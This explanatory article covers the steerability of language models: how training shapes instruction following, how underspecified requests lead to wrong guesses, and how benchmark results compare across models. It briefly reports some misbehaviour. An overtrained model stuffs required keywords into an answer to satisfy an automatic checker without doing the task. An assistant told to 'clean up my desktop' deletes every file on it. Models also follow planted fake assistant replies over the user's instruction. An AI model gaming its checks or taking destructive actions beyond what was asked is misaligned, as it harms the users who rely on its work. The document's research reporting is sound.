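# Steerability of language models: how instructions redirect a model, and how the result can miss what was meant

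## What steerability means

Steerability is how reliably a person can get the output they want from a language model by instructing it. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, and assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their makers have trained further to answer requests. Users rarely change the program itself. They type what they want in ordinary words, and the same model can summarise a contract or write a birthday poem. The result is sometimes what they had in mind, but often it is close and still wrong in some way they did not think to rule out.

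### One request, five results

Suppose the manager of a block of flats has this notice to put up:

> Contractors will shut off the water supply to all flats on Tuesday 12 May between 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. to replace a valve in the basement. Residents must store enough water beforehand and close all taps before they leave the building. The caretaker's office will answer enquiries.

She pastes it into an assistant and types "make this notice shorter and friendlier". Here are five replies she might get:

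- A version she would pin up as it stands: "Hello all! The water will be off in every flat on Tuesday 12 May, 9 a.m. to 1 p.m., while we replace a valve. Please fill a few bottles first and close your taps before you go out. Questions? Just ask the caretaker."
- A telegram: "Hi! Water off Tue 12 May, 9–1. Fill bottles, close taps. Thanks!"
- A warm rewrite of sensible length that gives the day as "Tuesday" and drops "12 May".
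- A warm, short first paragraph, followed by the old second paragraph word for word.
- A rewrite with a string of jokes about unwashed neighbours.

All five replies are shorter than the original and could pass for friendlier, so a checker that tested only for those two qualities would pass them all. They all succeed at instruction following, which means doing what the words of an instruction say. Tests usually score this as pass or fail. Only the first reply matches the manager's intent, which is the result she wants, whether or not her instruction states it. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) object to pass/fail scores because such scores give very different responses the same mark and hide changes in whatever the test does not measure.

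The telegram is a case of miscalibration, which is moving too far, or not far enough, in the direction requested. A version only two words shorter than the original would have the same fault at the other end. (The telegram has also lost the caretaker, so the errors do not always come separately.)

The missing date is a side effect, a change to something the request did not ask to change. Dropping "12 May" does make the notice shorter, but it is an error because the manager wanted the same facts in fewer words. Side effects get more serious when a model can act as well as write. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, counts sent emails, deleted files and money spent as side effects. In one of its examples of a misunderstood task, a user asks the assistant to "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it.

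The half-finished rewrite is an error of scope, which is the set of items, steps or files an instruction applies to. The manager meant the whole notice. For longer tasks with real-world actions, OpenAI wants the user and the assistant to agree on a scope beforehand, including which sub-goals the assistant may pursue and when it must stop to ask. Nobody does this for a notice about a valve, so the assistant has to work out the scope from the words "this notice" alone.

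The manager also expressed no view on many details, such as whether the notice should open with a greeting, whether it can use exclamation marks, and whether the reply should include a sentence of explanation. A model's defaults are what it does when the instructions don't cover something. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as the assistant's "best guess" in the absence of a stated preference, and distinguishes defaults that a hint can change from those that require an explicit instruction. A hint can change tone and style. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the default against swearing. Overriding the default of truthfulness takes an explicit instruction. Under this scheme, "friendlier" is enough reason for the model to add a greeting, but not to make a cheerful, false promise that the water will be back by ten.

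### Missing information and double meanings

The jokes and the missing date come from different weaknesses in the request. "Friendlier" is ambiguous because it can reasonably mean either "warmer" or "funnier". The request is also underspecified, because it leaves out two details that matter to the result. One is the requirement to keep facts such as the date, and the other is how much shorter the text should be.

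Researchers do not use "ambiguity" and "underspecification" consistently. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with information removed, treats underspecification as one of two types of ambiguity. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead counts both ambiguous and missing information as underspecification. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) uses a narrower definition than either, in which an underspecified request states the problem clearly and lacks only some fact about the case, as when a doctor has a clear question but no test result. The manager's unstated wish to keep the date would not qualify under that definition, though it causes the same kind of trouble.

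The distinction is useful whatever the two weaknesses are called, because ambiguity is easier to notice than omission. As *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* points out, the competing readings of an ambiguous request are there in its words. An omission has no such sign. A careful reader of "make this notice shorter and friendlier" may wonder what "friendlier" means, but nothing in the sentence would prompt them to think about dates.

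People also usually leave something out of their instructions. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which annotators had to convey a complete instruction, which they could see, through a chat window. They conveyed all of it only 34% of the time. Models fill many such gaps correctly, but *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) checked 60 plausible requirements across three tasks and found that models do so inconsistently.

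Huang and colleagues compared the two weaknesses. They wrote complete versions of 48 computer tasks, then made the goal, the context or the constraints of each either ambiguous or missing. In one task, the complete request is for a precise count of the lines in a file. The ambiguous request is for a suitable summary of the file, and the request with the goal missing identifies the file without specifying what to produce. The researchers ran five models in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its text and carries out the actions it proposes), for 20,160 runs in all. A run succeeded if it completed the original task and broke none of the original constraints, including any no longer in the request.

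Missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did, for goals, context and constraints alike. Part of this gap comes from the study's design, because nobody answered the models' questions and a run counted as unfinished even if the model sensibly stopped to ask for the goal. The researchers estimated that with full answers, missing goals would have lowered success slightly less than ambiguous ones. The gap for constraints would have hardly changed; a model that hasn't been told about a rule has little reason to ask about it.

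### What reaches the model

The manager typed six words and pasted a notice. The model may well have received a good deal more. In the format that OpenAI describes, the input is a list of messages, and each message has a role that records where it came from. The software converts the whole list into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, before the model processes it. An input can contain several layers:

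- The system prompt: standing instructions that a developer gives the model before the user writes anything, such as "You are an assistant for property managers". (OpenAI now reserves "system" for its own messages and files the application maker's instructions under "developer".)
- Examples. Developers may insert replies that the model never produced, and can use them to show the style or format they want.
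- The conversation so far, including anything that tools such as a web search have returned.
- The user's latest message, here the request and the pasted notice.

These layers differ in authority. Under OpenAI's rules, a developer's instruction overrides a user's when they conflict, and text from a tool or inside quotation marks has no authority by default. Even the manager's small request depends on this kind of distinction, because her notice contains orders to residents ("must close all taps") that the model has to treat as material to rewrite.

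The model's only information about this manager and this notice is that text. Its training supplies general knowledge, including what notices in stairwells tend to look like, but not the size of the noticeboard or the fact that half the residents missed the last notice because it gave no date. OpenAI makes the same point about its own assistant, which has only the current conversation to work from and seldom learns the user's circumstances or what will happen to the answer. Memory features and saved preferences help by adding to the text the model receives.

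The manager may not see all the text the model receives. If the developer of her app has written "keep every answer under fifteen words" into the system prompt, she gets a very short answer and can't tell why. In a very long conversation, ChatGPT may cut older messages to make room, according to OpenAI, and the user may not know which ones are gone. She could then be relying on an instruction that the model no longer receives.

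### From a product feature to a measured quantity

The term "steerability" became familiar through the launch of GPT-4 in March 2023. A month earlier, OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) had promised users more room to customise ChatGPT, after complaints about outputs that people found biased or offensive. OpenAI's *GPT-4* announcement, which the software developer Willison (2023) quoted on his blog on 14 March, claimed the company's "best-ever results (though far from perfect) on factuality, steerability", and on staying within limits. Under the heading "Steerability", the company explained that ChatGPT had so far had one fixed personality, and that developers could now set the model's style and task in the system message. The Hill, a Washington newspaper, described steerability as the ability to alter behaviour on command. It reported a demonstration in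 which GPT-4, set up as a Socratic tutor, responded to a question about a linear equation by inviting the user to start analysing it.

Steerability in this sense is a feature. A model is steerable if there is a place to put instructions and they have an effect. Researchers have since proposed definitions that address how large the effect is and whether it is the desired one, but these definitions measure rather different things.

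Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, measure how far instructions shift a model from its usual behaviour. They list principles in the system prompt, for example that it is important to keep organised and clean, and then ask the model whether various statements are something it would say. The distribution of answers is the model's profile. With D for the distance between two profiles, the index for a given direction is

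(D(unsteered, extreme) − D(steered, extreme)) / D(extreme, opposite extreme)

where the extreme profile belongs to a model that always answers in the requested direction. The index runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that the model moved the wrong way. Many models had limited steerability on this measure, partly because their usual behaviour already leaned to one side and partly because they moved more easily in one direction than in the other. The index rewards movement, though. A user who wanted a slightly more conscientious assistant and got a fanatical one would see a high score.

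Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, ask whether people arrive where they wanted to go. A disappointing result can mean that the model is incapable of the desired output, or that it is capable and the user could not get it out. They therefore split the shortfall in two:

best conceivable − achieved = (best conceivable − best producible) + (best producible − achieved)

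Each term is a value to the user. The first bracket is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap. To isolate the second, the researchers had a model generate an image, showed it to a participant, and asked the participant to reproduce it with the same model in five attempts. The model had already produced the target, so any failure had to come from the steering. Across ten image models and 554 targets, raters found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first only 62% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A smaller study with language models gave similar results, but most of this evidence is about images and comes from models that are now old. The same distinction applies to the manager, since an assistant that can write her ideal notice is of little use to her if her instructions do not get it to do so.

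Chang and colleagues also measure steerability against the user's goal, but they add the direction of the error. They score a rewritten text on several attributes at once, which distinguishes overshooting on length from an unwanted change in formality.

Companies also use the word more loosely. Anthropic's guide to one of its models, *Working with Claude Opus 4.7*, equates being "steerable" with following instructions strictly. By that standard, a model that takes "shorter" completely literally is highly steerable even if the notice it writes reads like a telegram, whereas by the standard of Vafa and colleagues it is steerable only if the manager ends up with a notice she can use.

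### Wanted and unwanted sensitivity

A useful assistant has to produce different notices for "shorter", "a bit shorter" and "half as long". Its flexibility comes from responding to differences of a word or two. But nothing in the text shows which differences the writer intended. If the manager types "friendlier" in May and "more friendly" in June, she probably wants the same thing, yet the model receives two different inputs. Miehling and colleagues, drawing on earlier work with psychological questionnaires, warn that models can react strongly and unpredictably to choices of wording that would not affect a person. A new model can also respond differently to the same wording. Anthropic advises users of Opus 4.7 to reread their standing instructions, because the model may apply an old "be brief" more strictly than its predecessor did.

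Models can also be less steerable than people want. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) reviews work in which models told to answer as a six-year-old or a struggling student drift back to answering like an articulate, knowledgeable assistant.

A good enough model could in principle tell meaningful differences between prompts from accidental ones, as a competent human editor mostly does. Making the model less responsive to every difference would not achieve this. Vafa and colleagues note that a model with only one possible output is perfectly steerable on their measure, since its users always get the best it can produce, but such a model is obviously worthless. The model has to respond to the meaningful differences and ignore the others, and it can only have learned which are which in training.

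## How training makes a model respond to instructions

A language model is first trained only to predict text. Developers give it a very large body of writing and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it assigns a higher probability to whichever token comes next. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. If the manager of the block of flats typed her request into a base model, it might continue with a second request or a complaint about the last notice, because people write such things after a sentence like hers. Further training, called post-training, turns the base model into an assistant, mainly by making an answer the most likely continuation.

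### Examples, then preferences

Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on pairs of instructions and good responses. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, give the objective as

minimise (1/k) × Σ −log p(response | instruction)

where the sum runs over k pairs and p is the probability that the model assigns to the response when it has the instruction in front of it. Since −log p grows as p shrinks, the training raises the probability of the good responses. Markers in the text separate the instruction from the response. Chat software later puts the same markers around a user's message, so the message arrives in the format in which the model learned to answer.

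Good example answers are slow to write, and each shows the model only one acceptable response, without showing which others are worse. For InstructGPT, presented in 2022, OpenAI also used people's comparisons of the model's answers. As Ouyang and colleagues describe in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, contractors first wrote example answers, and the team tuned the base model GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked several of the tuned model's answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a separate reward model to predict the rankings. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the tuned model produced new answers, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

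The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The larger model could almost certainly produce better text, but it had a much wider steerability gap, as Vafa and colleagues use the term.

Many developers now leave out the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

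### How much a base model already knows

Hewitt and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to follow instructions without being trained on them. They trained two base models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and OLMo, on about a thousand good responses with the instructions removed. Another language model then compared each model's replies with those of a version trained on both instructions and responses, and picked the better of each pair. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. The base Llama 2 won 2.4% of the time, and the version trained on responses alone won 43.3%. For OLMo, the win rate rose from 4.7% to 43.7%.

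Nothing in that training connected a response to a request, so the models must have learned the connection in pretraining. A second test supports this. Given an instruction, the base Llama 2 assigned a higher probability to the right response than to a good response to a different instruction in 80.4% of cases, slightly more often than the tuned model (77.4%). The base model could already match responses to instructions, but it seems to have assigned an even higher probability to some other kind of text.

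Even the wrong sort of response will do. Llama 2 trained only on poems, with their titles as instructions, still wrote recipes and biographies on request and won 22.9% of comparisons. School maths problems worked about as well. Chess games did not, and a model trained on them answered nearly everything with a chess game. The researchers finally did without training altogether and multiplied the base model's probability for each next word by a factor from three handwritten rules:

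p(word) ∝ p_base(word) × p_rules(word)

The rules make the model more likely to stop as its reply gets longer, make it less likely to repeat words, and change the probabilities of 15 particular words and symbols. With these rules, the model won 24.4% of comparisons.

The pretraining data may already have contained instructions with answers. Nobody outside Meta can rule this out for Llama 2, but OLMo's makers did not deliberately include any, and its results are similar. A bigger limitation is that the win rate measures whether a reply is a decent answer, not whether it kept to forty words or preserved a date. Earlier tests also call for caution. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) cut task definitions down to a statement of which outputs were allowed, and models trained on these did about as well as models trained on the full definitions. With little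 training data, an instruction-tuned model got 43% of classification answers exactly right, compared with 42.6% for a random baseline.

A model needs little training to become generally ready to answer requests, but more to do exactly what a request specifies. Developers may produce that general readiness without wanting it. Hewitt and colleagues advise anyone who tunes a model for one narrow job to test it as though it were a general-purpose chatbot, because it may behave like one on unfamiliar inputs.

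### Rewards that a program can check

A short program can check whether a reply follows an instruction such as "use at most forty words". Developers can use such programs in place of a reward model. The language model produces several answers to a prompt, the program checks each one, and training makes the compliant answers more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it needs no human judge once someone has written the checks.

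The same programs are convenient for testing models. IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023, has about 540 prompts built from 25 types of constraint, such as limits on length, capital letters and format. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) still treats it as a key benchmark, although by 2025 many models had passed 80% on it, some with only 2 billion parameters. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues suspected that models had learned IFEval's constraint types more than the general skill of following constraints, since developers were generating training data from the same 25 types. They built IFBench, with 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50%.

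The team, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), then wrote 29 more constraints for training, kept them separate from the test, and combined them with those from IFEval. Their results for Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, show what each stage contributes. AlpacaEval 2, in the last column, uses a language model to judge the general quality of replies.

| Training of Tülu 3 | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
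|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| Examples, then DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Standard release, with some checkable rewards | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| Examples, DPO, then intensive constraint training | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |

Intensive training on checkable constraints improves a model's performance on constraints it has not seen before, though it still fails more than half of them. Variety in the training helped, and training on prompts that combined up to five or six constraints gave better results than training on prompts with fewer constraints, even though no test prompt contained more than three. Scores fell when the model was trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20, which suggests that it had partly learned particular numbers.

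The last column shows the downside of overtraining. In one example, a prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices, and required an answer of at least 972 words with six highlighted sections and words such as "shoulder" and "interview". The overtrained model printed the required words in bold over and over. The program could count words and highlights, but it didn't check whether the model had worked out the price.

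Pyatkin and colleagues tried to repair this by adding a general reward model. An answer that met a constraint earned an extra point if the reward model also rated it well, and lost half a point otherwise. General quality recovered to 31.6, but IFBench fell back to 30, so most of the gain on new constraints disappeared. (The run may also have been shorter than the others, which makes the comparison a little unfair.)

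Nobody has written a program that checks for "friendlier", and a program can check that the notice still contains "12 May" only if somebody thinks to add that check beforehand. Researchers have also tried rewards based on how much a rewrite differs from the requested change, which fits the manager's problem more closely.

### The pull of the default assistant

Training a model to answer well also makes it settle into one way of answering. Suppose a user wants emails in her style and pastes in ten old ones. The model has to shift from its usual way of writing emails towards hers. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) calls this in-context steerability, and distinguishes it from using examples to bring out an ability the model already has, such as solving maths problems.

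One study compared base models from three families (Gemma, Llama and Qwen) with their instruction-tuned versions on tasks that require a model to adjust to information in the prompt, such as predicting one person's survey answers from that person's earlier ones. Instruction tuning made accuracy significantly worse in 35 of 76 comparisons and better in only 7. On general-ability tasks with the same set-up, it helped in 8 of 24 comparisons and hurt in 2.

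Accuracy may fall only slightly, as when Gemma's dropped from 42.1% to 40.4% on a values survey. But the average −log p of the person's real answer, the quantity that instruction tuning minimises, rose from 1.50 to 4.10 because the tuned model was much too confident in its wrong answers. Sorensen and colleagues suspect that post-training creates expectations that a few examples can't shift, or that it relies too heavily on tasks with one correct answer, but they did not test these explanations.

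The proposed remedy, Spectrum Tuning, starts again from the base model. Each training sequence contains a description of a task followed by many examples in random order, and the model learns to predict every output from what came before it. For the first output, the model has to spread probability across everything that fits the description. Each later output rewards it for adjusting to the examples so far. On multiple-choice tasks from new sources, the resulting models had a lower loss (−log p) than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons. Their accuracy mostly just matched the base models', so the method seems mainly to preserve flexibility that ordinary post-training damages, rather than to add more.

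An instruction can run into the same resistance, which is why a model playing a six-year-old in *Steer Model beyond Assistant* gives the melting point of iron as 1,538 degrees Celsius. The instruction has usually had some effect, only too little, and the paper's method amplifies that effect. At each step a model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The method computes the scores twice, once with the developer's system prompt (z_sys) and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant" (z_def), and generates from

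softmax(z_sys + α(z_sys − z_def))

The bracket is the change in scores caused by the system prompt, and α sets how much more of that change to add. Suppose that under the six-year-old prompt the token "1" scores 3 and "really" (as in "really hot") scores 2, while under the default prompt they score 4 and 0.5. Ordinary generation, with α = 0, favours "1". With α = 1 the scores become 2 and 3.5, so the model favours "really" and answers more like a child.

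The researchers tried this on five open models, none with more than 32 billion parameters. The gains were largest where the instruction went against the assistant's habits:

- Qwen 2.5 14B, told to imitate a student who is bad at maths, still got 91% of problems right. With α = 2 it got 11%.
- The same model, asked to write like someone of a given age, missed the target reading level by 3.4 school grades on average, and by 1.8 with α = 2.
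- Llama 3.1 8B, restricted to one subject, refused 18% of questions on other subjects, and 61% with α = 1.

On IFEval, where the instructions don't conflict with being helpful, α = 1 raised strict accuracy by 1 to 8.5 points. The text gives an average gain of 5.2 points, but the five models' individual results average about 3. At α = 2, four of the five models did worse than with no amplification.

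Amplification has other drawbacks. The restricted Llama's acceptance of legitimate questions fell from 99% to 73%. This problem largely went away when the default prompt in the formula was replaced with a description of the unwanted behaviour, an assistant that answers everything regardless of its role. With α = 3, the model then refused 63% of off-topic questions and still accepted 96% of legitimate ones, but it refused only 5% of disguised off-topic questions. The Qwen model that became convincingly bad at maths also got worse when told to play a strong student, falling from 92.5% to 75.5%. The method doubles the computation and needs access to the logits, so a user of a chat app can't apply it. Someone also has to choose α, and may set it too high.

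### When the conversation contradicts the instruction

Some of a base model's tendency to continue patterns remains after post-training. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) records a conversation in which Qwen3 wrote a long tutorial on nested Python functions. When the user then asked it to reflect on its response, it wrote the tutorial again.

Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, measured how strong this habit is. In one test, the user told the model to answer every question with "USA". The researchers then inserted question-and-answer turns in which the assistant appeared to have answered "EU" each time, and checked which answer the model gave to one more question. Other instructions called for a full response instead of a fixed phrase, such as a translation into Russian after a run of translations into French. The researchers varied the number of planted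 replies from 1 to 50 and tested 13 models, with 420 trials per model for each instruction.

The table gives results for seven of them. The switch point is the smallest number of planted replies at which a model followed the instruction half the time or less.

| Model | Fixed phrases: followed | Switch point | Full responses: followed | Switch point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | none up to 50 | 70% | 22 |
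| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

General ability does not explain the differences between models on fixed phrases, since neither a hard science test nor IFBench predicted the ranking. Camassa and Shiller leave Llama's resistance unexplained.

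Most models resisted the planted replies longer when they had to write full responses, such as translations of a question. This seems to be because the planted replies in those tasks differ from one another, which leaves nothing to copy word for word. A follow-up on three models suggests that engaging with the question is not the reason. When the models had to read each question and label it "science" or "humanities", they followed the planted replies as readily as they did with fixed phrases. When they had to ignore the question and write a few sentences about a random animal, they resisted at least as well as in the translation tasks. If variety is what matters, an app that sorts customer emails with one-word labels is more at risk from its own past mistakes than one that drafts replies.

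The content of the instruction also mattered, greatly for some models. Across the fixed phrases, Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87% of instructions that agreed with its training, such as saying that it loves being helpful or that the earth is round, and 6% of those that asked for the opposite. In the second group, both the planted replies and the model's training worked against the instruction.

Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, helped both models tested a great deal. Hermes-4 went from 2% to 68% on fixed phrases and from 4% to 60% on full responses. GPT-5.2 went from 10% or 17% (the paper gives both figures) to about 64% on fixed phrases, and from 57% to 92% on full responses. The remaining failures are of at least two kinds. In one, Hermes-4 noted that the user had asked for Russian but concluded from the 43 French translations so far that the user had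 probably meant French. A human assistant might well infer the same about someone who had let 43 wrong answers pass without comment. In the other, the model worked out that the earlier "EU" replies were mistakes and decided to answer "USA" from then on, but still answered "EU".

These conversations are artificial, since few users would continue after fifty wrong answers. But because Ai2 publishes its OLMo models at each stage of training, the tests can show which stages build resistance to a contradictory history. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found that during pretraining the small OLMo 3 tended to copy a pattern in its examples, while the 32-billion-parameter version more often did the underlying task, though this could suddenly break down. Camassa and Shiller tested a later 32-billion-parameter OLMo. After training on examples alone, it followed the instruction in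 4% of trials, both for fixed phrases and for full responses. DPO raised this to 11% for fixed phrases and 22% for full responses. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards then brought no further improvement, perhaps because scoring replies against a stated constraint gives the model no practice at resisting a contradictory history unless someone deliberately includes one.

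## How models fill in what an instruction leaves out

The manager who asked for a shorter, friendlier notice did not say that the new version should be in English, keep the date or fit on one page. Every instruction leaves out requirements like these, and the listener has to supply them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* notes that linguists treat this as an ordinary feature of human language. A model still has to write something when the instruction omits a detail, so it falls back on its defaults. The manager gets what she wanted only where those defaults happen to match her unstated requirements.

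### How often the defaults are right

*What Prompts Don't Say* measures how often models meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. The researchers chose three tasks (giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code) and listed 20 requirements for each. They collected candidates from published prompts, GPT-4o's brainstorming and its critiques of smaller models' answers, then kept those that at least one of three people thought important. Travel advice, for example, should mention visa rules and warn about weather that could spoil an activity.

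Each prompt stated the task in one line and listed ten of the 20 requirements. The researchers varied the ten so that every requirement appeared in half the prompts. Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini answered the prompts, and automatic checks tested each answer against all 20 requirements, including the ten its prompt left out.

When a prompt left out a requirement, the share of answers that met it fell by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by 93.1 points in the worst case. Each case tested one model on one prompt that omitted one requirement. In 41.1% of cases, though, at least 98% of answers met the missing requirement anyway. That figure was only 25.1% on two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning, so it depends a good deal on the task and on who wrote the list of requirements.

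The models did best on format, reliably meeting 70.7% of omitted format requirements, such as starting with a short summary. This is probably because post-training rewards habits that suit nearly every task. They reliably met just 22.9% of requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as the weather warning. Models met 65.2% of the requirements from published prompts without being told, compared with 21.5% of those from the critiques. Some of that gap comes from the method, since the critiques were meant to find failures, but it also suggests that much of what developers write in prompts asks for things the model would do anyway.

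Small omissions add up quickly. Suppose a prompt leaves out three requirements and the model has a 41% chance of reliably meeting each one. If the three chances are independent, the chance that it reliably meets all of them is

0.41 × 0.41 × 0.41 ≈ 0.07

or about 7%. This is a chance of near-perfect reliability, and a single answer does better. On the health and lesson tasks, individual answers met omitted requirements 59.5% of the time, which gives about 21% for three together.

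But independence is only an assumption. A model that tends to use tidy headings will probably meet several format requirements at once, which raises the joint figure. Other requirements conflict. In 11.4% of pairs, stating one requirement cut compliance with the other by more than five points, and compliance fell by up to 41.1 points when writing for beginners was paired with describing error handling or software dependencies. Depending on how the three requirements interact, the true figure could lie anywhere from zero to 41%. It also depends on the type of requirement, since the same calculation gives 35% for three format requirements and 1% for three conditional ones.

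A default that works today may also fail after a small change to the prompt or the model. Compliance varied across prompts more than twice as much for omitted requirements as for stated ones. After updates to GPT-4o and Llama 3, compliance fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of omitted requirements, almost double the rate for stated ones. One minor update to GPT-4o in 2024 made it 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. A developer who had never asked for skimmable text would have had no reason to test for it.

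She could find the gap by reading outputs, but this takes longer than one might expect. If p is the chance that a given output breaks the requirement and she notices, the number of outputs she must read to have a 95% chance of spotting the problem is

N = log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

If a rule matters for one input in five, and the model breaks it half the time when it matters, then p is only 0.1 even if she notices every violation. She then needs to read 29 outputs, and another 29 whenever the prompt or the model changes.

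Models follow long lists of requirements less reliably and sometimes do better with a shorter prompt, so stating every requirement isn't a full solution. The researchers therefore tried to automate the choice of what to say. They started from prompts for Llama 3.3 70B that listed 19 of the 20 requirements. One optimiser rewrote the prompt repeatedly, guided by a compliance score for each requirement, and gained 5.8 points. Another only chose which requirements to state and which to leave to the model's defaults. It gained 3.8 points and made the prompts more than 40% shorter.

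The average gain was 4.8 points, but it varied widely between tasks. On travel advice, neither optimiser gained a full point. On code explanation, an ordinary optimiser without the detailed scores came within 0.2 points of the better one when given the same budget, though it took 2.8 times as long. Both optimisers need the list of requirements to start with, so they can't help with a requirement that nobody has thought of.

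### When every sample contains the same guess

If an instruction leaves something out, a model might fill it in differently on different attempts, and the differences would show where the gap is. Several coding tools depend on this. They have a model write multiple programs for the same request, run them on the same inputs, and ask the user a question if the programs behave differently.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested whether the differences appear. One of their examples is a request for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. On every attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a program that returns the largest number, whether whole or decimal. The intended answer was the largest whole number.

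The main experiment used 378 beginners' programming tasks from the MBPP benchmark, with descriptions that other researchers had rewritten to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 32B each wrote ten programs per task. Depending on the model and the kind of rewriting, all ten programs behaved identically on 50% to 73% of the tasks. On 23% to 55% of the tasks, all ten behaved identically and were wrong, compared with 10% to 16% for the original descriptions.

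The rewriting did make the programs differ more on average, so disagreement is still a useful sign that a request is unclear, but agreement is poor evidence that it is clear. Repeated samples show how a model divides its probability among the possible readings, and a model can put most of that probability on one reading even when the words allow several. If a model gives one reading a probability of 95%, ten samples will all follow that reading about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6). At 99%, they will all follow it about 90% of the time.

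More samples help, but a developer would need many. Richter and Papadakis calculate that it would take about 300 programs per task to be 95% confident that any other reading has less than a 1% chance of appearing. For the 378 tasks, that would cost over $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even then, the developer would know only that the model strongly prefers one reading, not whether it is the one the user wanted.

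The researchers also simulated a tool that asks a question only when the programs differ, with GPT-4.1-mini writing the code and another model playing the user. The tool delivered a wrong program without asking anything on 23% of the ambiguous tasks, 32% of the incomplete ones and 50% of the contradictory ones. Its questions could only be about differences among its own programs, so if they all got the main point of the task wrong and differed on some rare input, it asked about the rare input.

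In these figures, a program is "wrong" if it failed the benchmark's original tests. A sensible reading of an ambiguous request can fail them, and any programmer given a contradictory request is unlikely to pass. The omissions were also artificial. On two other benchmarks, whose descriptions contain sample inputs and outputs, rewriting lowered the success rate much less, probably because the examples clarify some of what the wording leaves unclear.

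Factual questions show a similar pattern. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) took 142 questions and removed the person or thing each was about. A question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, answered both versions.

The models asked for the missing information, or declined to answer, on 33.7% of the incomplete questions. They answered the rest, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. The best evidence comes from the 469 pairs in which a model answered both versions of the same question. In 97 of them a right answer turned wrong when the subject was missing, and in 20 a wrong answer turned right. (Some shortened questions still gave strong clues, which helps explain how so many guesses were correct.)

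A reader would rarely have known that an answer was a guess. Only 27 of 471 answers to the incomplete questions (5.7%) included the assumed subject or a note that something was missing. Words such as "might" or "I think" appeared in 27.3% of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Whether a model should ask or guess depends on the drawbacks of each, but if it guesses, stating its assumption at least lets the user correct it.

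These results have some limitations. The system prompt told the models to be concise, which may have discouraged them from asking for clarification, and all five ran with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting. Scorers at first marked many requests for clarification as errors, and the team later relabelled 247 replies. Fourteen of the questions referred to answer options the models never received. Without those questions, the error rate still rose from 34.1% to 48.8%.

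### The car wash question

In February 2026 a Mastodon user told four chat assistants "I want to wash my car", said the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk, which would have left the car behind.

The question spread widely. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes one camp that took the answers as proof that language models lack common sense, and another that blamed the question for leaving out too much. The second camp has a point about one early version. The blog post *The Car Wash Test* quotes a wording that gives the distance from the house and asks whether to walk or drive, but never mentions washing a car. Someone who wanted to buy a gift card could sensibly walk.

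The famous wording states the purpose and leaves out only that the car has to come along, which most people work out for themselves. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich reports that 71.5% of 10,000 people chose driving when they had to pick either walking or driving. The test, run by a company that sells access to models, also put the question to 53 models ten times each. Only five chose driving every time, and 33 never did.

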